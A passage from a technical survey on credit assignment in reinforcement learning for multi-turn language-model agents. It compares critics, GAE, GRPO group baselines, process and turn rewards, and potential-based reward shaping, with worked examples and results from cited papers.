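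These three studies gave the policy a reward for every attempt. *MURPHY*'s baseline used a final reward, and its first-attempt accuracy rose in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other three. The largest changes were a rise from 19.9% to 28.3% for OLMo-2 on MBPP and a fall from 74.2% to 70.3% for Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval. Practice with messages can therefore improve a model's retries without improving its first attempts, so some methods train on the messages directly.

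If no one can run the model's programs after training, the model may be able to predict the test results itself. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) proposes a variant of RLEF in which the policy predicts what its program would print for each test input, compares this with the expected output, and then either submits the program or fixes it. Early predictions may be so unreliable that the policy learns to ignore them, so training starts with real test results and can switch to predicted ones later.

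## Critics that estimate value partway through

In RLEF, Gehring and colleagues used a critic, which predicts the reward, to determine how much credit to give each attempt. If the predicted reward rises after an attempt, the attempt probably helped.

### What a critic predicts

The critic estimates the value $V(s_t)$ of the text so far, $s_t$. This is the average reward the current policy would still receive if it continued from $s_t$ many times. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the value is the probability of success.

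Suppose a critic predicts 0.3 before the first attempt at the remainder task. The first program crashes, but the prediction rises to 0.5 because the error message points to a mistake that is easy to fix, and many other first attempts would have left the policy worse off. The second program is too slow, and the policy has only one attempt left to find a different method, so the prediction falls to 0.4. The third program passes every test and earns a reward of 1.

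A critic usually starts as a copy of a language model. Gehring and colleagues replaced the output layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next token, with a new layer that gives a single number. Training the critic needs no labels beyond the rewards. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm adjusts the critic's weights $\phi$ to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and what the policy went on to earn:

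$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t)^2\big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the total reward from point $t$ to the end. Some rollouts that reach a similar situation succeed and others fail, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their $R_t$ values. The correct values change as the policy improves, so the critic has to keep training alongside it.

### Dividing the final reward between turns

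To turn predictions into credit, the algorithm looks at how much each step changes them:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, and the value after the last step is zero because nothing remains to be earned. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced for simulated robots, adds up these changes from the current step onward and gives later ones less weight:

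$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Both settings lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a success two attempts later counts as 0.81. This changes the training objective, and researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models. The other setting, $\lambda$, changes only how the algorithm estimates the advantage. With $\lambda = 0$, it evaluates an attempt using the critic's next prediction. With both settings at 1, the later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual reward minus the prediction before the attempt.

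For the successful rollout, with $\gamma = 1$, the advantages are:

| | Attempt 1 (crash) | Attempt 2 (too slow) | Attempt 3 (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the attempt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0.5$ | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Advantage with a group mean of 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

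With $\lambda = 0$, the three advantages add up to 0.7, the difference between the final reward and the first prediction. The critic divides this amount among the attempts, and the slow program gets a negative share even though the rollout succeeded. But no test or judge scored the slow program separately. An ordinary critic spreads the final reward over the turns without adding outside information.

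If the third program had failed, the advantages with $\lambda = 0$ would have been +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The first two are the same as before because they depend only on predictions. If the critic's estimate after a crash is too high, every program that crashes in this way gets too much credit, and averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove this bias unless the critic improves. With $\lambda = 1$, a failure would have given −0.3, −0.5 and −0.4, because the actual result affects every attempt's advantage. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and its mistakes add noise but no bias. But the first attempt also gets credit or blame for luck in the later ones. Compared with $\lambda = 1$, values between 0 and 1 add some bias but reduce noise.

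### Group baselines over many turns

Developers can also apply GRPO to groups of complete multi-turn rollouts. The group's mean reward then estimates the value of the starting prompt, because the prompt is the only situation that all the rollouts are sure to share. After the first turn, one program may have crashed, another may have timed out and a third may have printed a wrong answer. Estimating the value of each of these situations in the same way would take a new group of rollouts from each.

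Mishra and colleagues argue that this biases GRPO's advantage more and more as the rollout goes on. They write the bias at turn $h$ as

$$\text{Bias}_h = \sum_{h'=1}^{h-1} r_{h'} + v(s_h) - v(s_0),$$

where the sum covers the rewards already earned, $v(s_h)$ is the true value at that turn and $v(s_0)$ is the value of the prompt. The formula correctly describes an error in the advantage, but this error does not bias the gradient. Suppose the group mean is 0.3 and the policy has reached a point where it succeeds 40% of the time. Its next attempt gets an advantage of +0.7 in 40% of cases and −0.3 in the other 60%, which averages +0.1 when it should average zero. But the extra 0.1 applies equally to every program that the policy could write at this point, so it cancels like any other baseline. Mishra and colleagues prove this cancellation earlier in the same paper for all baselines that depend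 only on the situation before the action. Rewards from earlier turns cancel for the same reason, since the policy has already earned them.

The linear growth that they describe comes from the sum of earlier rewards. With only a final reward, this sum is zero, and the rest of the formula can't exceed 1 in size if rewards are 0 or 1. A constant baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unbiased however many turns there are. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation and clipping do change the gradient, but they also do so for single responses.)

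GRPO's constant baseline makes credit assignment coarser and adds noise. If the policy reaches a point from which it succeeds 90% of the time, a baseline of 0.3 gives almost every rollout from there an advantage of +0.7. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, is 0.45. With the correct baseline of 0.9, it would be 0.09.

Longer tasks add more noise. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise scale of GRPO's gradient, roughly the number of rollouts at which the noise in an update is as large as the average update. When they lengthened a simulated pendulum task from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533. For a simulated running robot, it rose from 144 to 4,032. These policies were small networks, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but in language models too, the upper limit on the gradient's variance grows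 in proportion to the number of actions.

### One value per token or per turn

A token-level critic predicts a value after every token, so different parts of one program can get different advantages. A turn-level critic predicts once per turn, just before the policy responds, so the whole response gets one advantage.

Li and colleagues argue in *Turn-PPO* that predicting at every token makes the critic's task harder, because a step within a response adds a single token, while a step between responses adds a whole block of text from the environment. The size of a step also determines how quickly $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later changes in value. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and each step is a turn, a change ten steps later still has 35% of its weight. If each step is a token, a change 100 tokens later has less than 0.003% of its weight, and many responses are far longer than that. Li and colleagues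 found that token-level PPO needed both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1, while their turn-level version worked best with $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\lambda$ at 0.9.

They compared both versions with GRPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked positions. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
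|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The three methods performed about equally where GRPO remained stable, so the evidence for critics in this experiment comes from the three settings in which GRPO's training collapsed. Li and colleagues tried three changes to prevent the collapse on WebShop: no longer dividing by the standard deviation, dropping the penalty for drifting from the original model, and using more questions with fewer rollouts each. The first two made no difference, and the third only delayed the collapse. They attribute the collapse to equal credit and noisy advantages, but GRPO gives equal credit in the stable settings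 too, so equal credit can't be the whole explanation. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and two environments are too few to establish a general rule.

The critic may account for only part of the gap between the two kinds of PPO on Sokoban. Turn-level PPO also clips whole responses instead of single tokens, so it discards far more of the data on which the policy has changed a lot, which can also stabilize training.

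The comparison in RLEF is cleaner because Gehring and colleagues changed only the critic and the advantages computed from it. With a turn-level critic, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.0% of the test problems and 17.2% of the validation problems, compared with 13.7% and 13.1% with a token-level critic. The difference on the test set is about four of 165 problems.

Some newer work also favors larger units. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the critic's predictions at the boundaries between complete actions, and it beat other common methods on question answering, academic paper search and text-based games. Ren and colleagues found that, late in training, a critic's predictions fitted the actual rewards better with turn-level policy updates. But they ran each method only once per model size, and the better fit may reflect differences in the rollouts each policy produced.

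Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. After 400 training steps, the model scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with a token-level critic and at most 87.3% with a turn-level one. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, the scores were 66.8% and 62.8%. A turn in this task can contain a long chain of reasoning, so a single advantage for the whole turn may hide more of the useful differences between tokens than when a turn is one short program.

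### Why critics fail on long answers

A critic takes up memory and is difficult to train. Li and colleagues found that the critic's learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, had to be five to ten times the policy's. Slight changes to either rate could make training unstable or cause it to fail.

The worst failures occurred on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO with its usual settings to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. After training, it scored 5.6% on the AIME, compared with 35.8% for a model trained with GRPO.

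Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening to the critic's starting weights. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and so tends to give incomplete ones low scores. As an answer gets longer, the predicted value rises even if the reasoning is no better than expected. GAE adds up these rises, and early tokens have the most rises after them, so their advantages are inflated the most. Training then favors early tokens over later ones, and the answers get shorter.

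The second cause was $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues point out that a common setting of 0.95 also determines the critic's training targets. At this setting, the final reward has only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens before the end of the answer, and practically none at 1,000 tokens. The critic then learns its early predictions mostly from its own later predictions, which may also be wrong.

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each problem. Before reinforcement learning begins, it trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets but keeps a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. These changes raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%. In a longer comparison with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two scored almost the same on science questions and programming, so VC-PPO's advantage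 was specific to the kind of mathematics that dominated the training data.

Yuan and colleagues compared a corrected version of PPO with ordinary GRPO. DAPO, which has no critic, reached 50% from the same base model with its own fixes. The results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that careful tuning mattered at least as much as the choice between using a critic and comparing answers within a group.

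The policy's own $\lambda$ also made a large difference. The AIME score was 34.3% at 0.9, about 42% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Yuan and colleagues argue that they can use any critic here without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction at the current token. With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage still includes predictions for later tokens, and errors in those bias the gradient, although in this experiment the reduction in noise evidently outweighed the bias.

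A fixed $\lambda$ suits some answer lengths better than others. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, therefore adapts it to the length $l$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

Longer answers get a $\lambda$ closer to 1, so the actual final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of any long answer. This weight is 14% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 51% for $\alpha = 1.5$.

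Initializing the critic well is still a concern in newer work. Hou and colleagues found that they needed much more data to pretrain it, and *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of an uncalibrated critic as its central problem. The critic in *SPPO* (2026) predicts one value for the prompt and none partway through the answer. This value replaces the group mean, so the model can be trained with a single answer per question, but every token in the answer again gets the same advantage.

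### Values without a critic

An algorithm can estimate the value of a situation by continuing from it several times, without training a critic. *VinePPO* (2024) does this for mathematical reasoning. If four out of ten continuations from the middle of a solution reach the right answer, the estimated value is 0.4. This estimate is unbiased because it uses the policy's actual results. *VinePPO* found that PPO's learned critic made biased predictions.

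Ten continuations still leave a standard error of about 0.15, which is more than the difference between the values before the second and third attempts in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 100 continuations. That may be practical for a short solution, but even ten continuations from each turn of a 64-turn task would require 640 partial rollouts for every complete one. The environment must also be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy for text but harder for a website or a running program.

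In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds per step in simple games, which was too slow for this method. They continue the game with random moves instead. Random moves take very little compute, but the resulting estimates are of a position's value for a random player, which may differ from its value for the trained policy.

*FOCUS* (2026) trains a critic on the results of continuations, which it samples only from situations where they are expected to reduce the critic's errors most. With the same amount of generated text per training step, it outperformed GRPO and VinePPO on legal reasoning, web search and finding relevant code. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.4%, 7.2 points above the best alternative.

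Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), finds comparisons in rollouts that the algorithm has already collected. Suppose several rollouts in an online shop reach the same page of search results. Some open the first product and others search again, so their later rewards show which action worked better from that page. *State2State* (2026) gives the resulting advantage as

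$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t).$$

Here $A^E$ compares whole rollouts, as in GRPO, $A^S$ compares actions taken from the same state, and $\omega$ is the weight on $A^S$. GiGPO needs neither a critic nor extra rollouts, and it beat earlier methods on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a simulated household.

States repeat often in a small shop or household, but two rollouts rarely produce exactly the same program. When no state repeats, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Two visits to the same page can also differ in ways that matter. If the shop allows ten actions, a policy with eight left is in a better position than one with two left.

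### Batch size and the choice of method

Critics and group means both reduce noise, so their relative merits depend on how many rollouts each update uses. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe the expected agreement between an update and the true gradient as approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts per update, $\nu$ is the noise scale and $c$ measures how closely the method's average update points in the right direction. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but no batch can raise the agreement above $c$.

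Suppose GRPO has a perfect average direction, $c = 1$, and a noise scale of 4,000, while a biased critic lowers $c$ to 0.8 but reduces the noise scale to 1,000. The critic gives higher agreement than GRPO with 128 rollouts per update (0.27 versus 0.18), but lower agreement with 16,384 (0.78 versus 0.90).

The training runs, in which a 4-billion-parameter model carried out tasks in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns, followed this pattern. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. With 2,048 rollouts, the two methods tied, but GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation because it had no critic to train.

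On short mathematics problems, PPO outperformed GRPO at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO had matched or overtaken it by 1,024. GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. However, the terminal experiments had only one training run per setting and used different models from the mathematics experiments.

Much of the critic's benefit may come from providing a better baseline rather than from replacing later rewards with predictions. In the simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so that the critic served only as a baseline. The scores stayed within 0.004 of those for PPO that relied lightly on the critic's later predictions.

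### Large agent training runs in 2026

In March 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* described GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents. Since then, several projects on long tasks have used critics.

The largest is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on agent tasks using SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues that samples one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. GRPO can't train on any rollout in a group until the slowest one finishes, and by then the policy may have changed several times.

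Hou and colleagues compared GRPO and SAO on the 30-billion-parameter model, using the same protection against outdated rollouts for both. On SWE-bench Verified, with up to 300 turns per repair, the model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after SAO. On AIME 2025, GRPO reached 93.5% and SAO 97.3%. SAO's lead depended on how they trained the critic. SAO updates the critic twice for each policy update and freezes its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. When they trained those layers too, the AIME score fell to 90.6%, below GRPO's, although this version still beat GRPO on BeyondAIME.

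Training with a single rollout per prompt does not strictly require a critic. Hou and colleagues also tried using the average of the last eight rewards on each prompt as a baseline, but this reached only 79.8% on AIME 2025. Their batches contained 128 rollouts. PPO also led at that batch size in Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, so a much larger batch might have narrowed the gap with GRPO.

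*T1* (2026), which trains an agent for terminal tasks, also uses PPO with a full-size critic. It trains the critic on the whole task collection before the policy's first update, and it sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with PPO, partly because the software around such an agent often splits one session into several training samples, for example when it summarizes earlier work or passes a task to a second agent. These samples share a final result but start from different text, which makes it hard to form a consistent group for GRPO. PPO's critic can value each sample from the text it contains.

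### Critics that read more than the policy

Critics normally add no outside information, but some of these do. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the critic could read a reference solution to each mathematics problem, or the hidden tests and target state for each terminal task. The policy never saw this material, but the material influenced its training through the advantages. PPO therefore had information that GRPO lacked, which may explain part of its lead.

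Extra information of this kind does not bias a baseline if it is independent of the policy's current action, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition because it existed before the rollout began. KAT-Coder's critic may also receive final test results, later turns and the final reward, all of which can depend on the action it is helping to evaluate. In the extreme case, a critic that receives the final reward could output it as its prediction at every turn. If there were no other rewards, every advantage would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

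## Rewarding individual steps and turns

A critic normally divides up the final reward without adding outside information. Training can also add intermediate rewards to the rollout, such as a score for each line of a solution or each web search. Because these rewards count toward the total that training maximizes, they can change what the policy learns to do as well as how quickly it learns.

### How a step's reward enters the update

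An action can't affect rewards that the policy has already received. The policy gradient therefore weights each action by the sum of the rewards from that point on, minus a baseline. In the remainder task, the scale from *SecureCodeRL* gives the three programs 0.2, 0.8 and 1 if the slow one passes half its tests. The sums are then 2.0 for the first, 1.8 for the second and 1.0 for the third. In PPO, a step's reward is the term $r_t$ in $\delta_t$, and GAE passes it back to earlier steps.

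For group-relative methods, *DeepSeekMath* proposed a form of GRPO that it calls process supervision. A process reward model scores every reasoning step in all the answers to a prompt. The algorithm pools these scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones:

$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\; e_{i,j} \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

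Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score for step $j$ of answer $i$, $e_{i,j}$ is the position of that step's last token, and $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of all step scores in the group.

Suppose a group has two answers of three steps each, and one answer goes wrong in its last step. The mean score is 0.767 and the standard deviation is 0.256.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer, scores | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
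| Sound answer, advantages | +1.56 | +1.04 | +0.52 |
| Faulty answer, scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Faulty answer, advantages | −1.56 | −2.08 | −2.21 |

The faulty step gets the strongest push down, whereas a final reward would have pushed all three steps down equally. But the first step of the faulty answer gets −1.56 despite its good score, because the sum includes the later error. An answer with more above-average steps also has a larger sum, so the formula favors splitting sound reasoning into many small steps.

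*DeepSeekMath* compared this form with final-reward GRPO on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Step scores gave higher accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, though the paper shows this only as curves. The final reward came from a learned reward model, so the result doesn't show that step scores would beat an exact check of the answer, which later GRPO training usually uses.

### Early experiments with step labels

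Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared training on solution steps with training on final answers alone, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics. To train on steps, the model imitated human-written solutions or learned from people's judgments of individual steps. Training on final answers alone led to a similar share of wrong answers and needed fewer labels.

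The two signals differed in how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. To make such cases rare, Uesato and colleagues needed either step-based training or a learned reward model whose scores resembled step labels. Their best results lowered the share of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. This is expected from the policy gradient, since a final reward gives faulty reasoning full credit whenever it reaches the right number.

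*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) mainly compared ways of selecting answers. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems, and a process reward model was trained to predict the labels. For each of 500 test problems, this model chose one of 1,860 solutions. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

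The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on these scores. The experiment shows that step labels can produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not that the judge's scores make a better reward, because a model trained on those scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### Where step scores come from

Human labels for individual steps are expensive and often wrong. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in Lightman and colleagues' collection are incorrect.

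A program can label each step of a solution by continuing the solution several times from the end of that step. Zhang credits this approach to Math-Shepherd, which labels a step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. *DeepSeekMath* built the training data for its reward models in the same way. VinePPO also samples continuations, but for every update, whereas this approach needs them only to train the reward model.

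These labels measure whether the model can still succeed after a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If the model has a 5% chance of finishing a hard problem from a correct step, eight continuations will all fail about 66% of the time, making the step look wrong. A mistake will also look correct if the model usually notices and repairs it.

**Final results.** A third approach gets step scores from a model that has seen only whether finished answers were correct. It uses the fact that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If two language models read the same answer, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is therefore a sum over tokens:

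$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which trains the model $\pi_\phi$ so that the left side is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Each term on the right is the reward for one token. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives a token a probability of 0.2, the token's reward is $0.69\beta$ when $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.4 and $-0.69\beta$ when $\pi_\phi$ gives it 0.1. PRIME keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on new rollouts so that it can adapt as the policy changes.

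Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to agents in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, with a method now known as iStar. Their scorer learns from pairs of rollouts in which one had a better result than the other. It gives one score to each response because, they argue, a separate reward for every token adds too much noise in long tasks. The algorithm normalizes the response scores across the group and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole rollout. Because the scorer needs only a ranking of rollouts, the method also works for conversations that a judge model has graded.

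The scorers in PRIME and iStar, like a critic, learn from final results which parts of a rollout tend to accompany success, so they add no new information about the task. They may assign credit better than GRPO does, but they can't detect that a particular search returned an irrelevant page unless such searches have visibly affected the final results of earlier rollouts.

### Rewards for turns with tools

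Tool use divides a rollout into turns, and a program can often check what each call returned. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to compare three reward schemes: a final reward only, turn rewards added into one final sum, and a separate reward at the end of each turn.

In the GRPO experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia in its first turn and answered a question in its second. The turn rewards included up to 0.2 for a working search call and up to 0.5 for results that contained the answer. In the PPO experiment, an agent could take up to four turns, and a 120-billion-parameter judge model scored each turn. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

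| Reward | GRPO, two turns | PPO, up to four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0% | 43.2% |
| Turn rewards added into the final reward | 33.5% | 42.9% |
| Separate reward for each turn | 50.1% | 44.7% |

GRPO's score of zero comes from a failed training run. The model scored 4.7% before training, and after training on final rewards it no longer made working search calls. A comparison with that run is therefore weak evidence about a well-tuned final reward.

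The 16.6-point difference between the other two GRPO versions is more informative because both received the same kinds of reward. With separate rewards, the search turn gets one advantage for the quality of the search and another for the final answer. The answer turn gets only the advantage for the answer, so a poor answer no longer gets credit for a good search before it.

This version of GRPO compares several actions from the same point in the rollout, so it needs $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for $K$ turns with $G$ samples each. With two turns, this is the same number as ordinary GRPO uses. With four turns and eight samples, it is 512 rollouts per question. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of turns.

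PPO avoids both restrictions by placing each turn's reward on the last token of that turn. There, the separate rewards gained only 1.5 points over the final reward. Part of this may come from formatting, since 99.9% of the answers had the right format with turn rewards and 89.5% with the final reward, and format errors can stop a correct answer from counting. The 42.9% for merged rewards comes from another paper's run. (The scores listed for its seven datasets average 41.9%.)

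When Wei and colleagues split each rollout into separate single-turn training examples, training with turn rewards produced lower accuracy (29.3%) than training with the final reward (33.5%). The policy often earned high turn rewards despite answering fewer questions correctly, probably because nothing connected a turn's reward to what happened afterward.

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler turn rewards in its algorithm, GTPO. A turn loses 0.1 if it contains a format error, and the last turn earns 1 if the answer is correct. For each turn, GTPO sums the rewards from that turn onward, with a discount factor of 0.9, and normalizes the sums over all turns of all rollouts in the group. A failed rollout can also earn up to 0.5 if its code resembles the code in successful rollouts on the same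 problem.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python averaged 51.3% with GTPO and 49.8% with GRPO. Ding and colleagues describe this as a 3.0% improvement, which is relative. In a separate set of shorter comparisons, they added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Method | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.1% | 20.6% |
| With turn rewards | 72.2% | 20.2% |
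| With discounting as well | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| With partial credit for similar code as well | 72.5% | 21.3% |

The turn rewards account for most of the gain on MATH 500 and none on the harder AIME problems. Besides credit assignment, they also change the penalty for format errors. In the GRPO baseline, a single format error anywhere reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0, while in GTPO it reduces the reward by 0.1. A GRPO run with the milder penalty might have gained some of the same five points.

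### A score for a turn and credit for it

A score measures how good the current output is, but credit should measure how much the turn changed the course of the rollout. Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO*, argue that developers often treat the two as the same. The difference is clear in a rollout of five programs for one problem:

| Turn | Program | Share of tests passed | Change from previous turn | Gain over best so far |
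|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow method | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Fast method with a bug | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Fast method, bug fixed | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Same program again | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Unnecessary edit that breaks it | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |

If the score itself is the reward, turn 4 gets as much for copying a program as turn 3 does for repairing it, and the harmful edit in turn 5 gets more than the slow first program. Rewarding the change in score fixes these errors but penalizes turn 2, which introduced the method that solved the problem.

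TCPO first scores each turn by its gain over the best earlier score. Once the policy has solved the problem, TCPO adds a reward for keeping the solution and a penalty for breaking it. If a turn before success brings no gain, as with turn 2, TCPO bases its credit on the best score that follows. It compares that score with those of other rollouts that were also stuck at the same turn.

This comparison can still credit a turn for a lucky repair made later. TCPO therefore takes a few stuck turns in which the policy wrote an unusually improbable response, samples eight other responses from the same point, and scores them. If the nine scores are not all the same, the turn's credit is the original response's score minus the average of the alternatives' scores.

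Liao and colleagues tested these choices on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one turn of eight rollouts.

| Basis for each turn's credit | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the whole rollout | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Score of the turn | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change in score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Gain over best so far, with rewards for keeping a solution and penalties for breaking it | 62.2% | 31.5% |
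| Later scores as well | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Sampled alternatives as well (full TCPO) | 65.2% | 32.2% |

On MATH-500, 6.2 of the 8.6 points gained came from better use of scores that were already available, though on LiveCodeBench most of the gain came from using turn scores at all. Before training, the model solved a suspiciously low 29.8% of the MATH-500 problems in eight rollouts, while DeepSeek reported 89.1% for the same model with a single answer per problem. Liao and colleagues limited each response to 8,192 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

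### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress can make a worse policy earn more than a better one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) identified a safe form in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. A developer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation $s$ is. Each step from $s$ to the next situation $s'$ then earns the extra reward

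$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards in a rollout sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential at the end is always zero, every rollout from the same prompt gets the same total extra reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in some task.

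Suppose a problem has ten tests, the policy has up to three attempts, and the final reward is 1 for passing all the tests. The potential is the share of tests that the latest program passes. It is zero before the first attempt and after the rollout ends.

| Behavior | Final reward | With the share passed added each time | With potential-based rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all 10 tests at once | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
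| Passes 4, then 8, then 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Passes 9 three times | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |

If each attempt earns the share of tests it passes, a policy that never solves the problem can earn more than one that solves it immediately, by collecting partial credit over several attempts. With potential-based rewards, three successive attempts that pass 4, 8 and all 10 tests get extra rewards of +0.4, +0.4 and −0.8, which sum to zero. The last is negative because the potential returns to zero when the rollout ends.

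Without this return to zero, the guarantee would no longer hold. The total would be the final reward plus the share of tests that the last program passes. A method that passes every test 40% of the time and none otherwise would earn 0.8 on average, while one that always passes nine of the ten tests, and so never solves the problem, would earn 0.9.

The guarantee also limits what potential-based rewards can achieve. From any situation $s$, the remaining extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the policy does next. If the algorithm sums all later rewards without discounting, the potential therefore acts as a baseline, which can make the updates less noisy if it predicts success well but doesn't change the average update. In the rollout that passes 4, 8 and 10 tests, the sums from the three steps are 1, 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 1 each time. When $\lambda$ is below 1, an immediate change in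 potential counts for more than the later changes that cancel it. Actions then get credit sooner, but a misleading potential biases the update.

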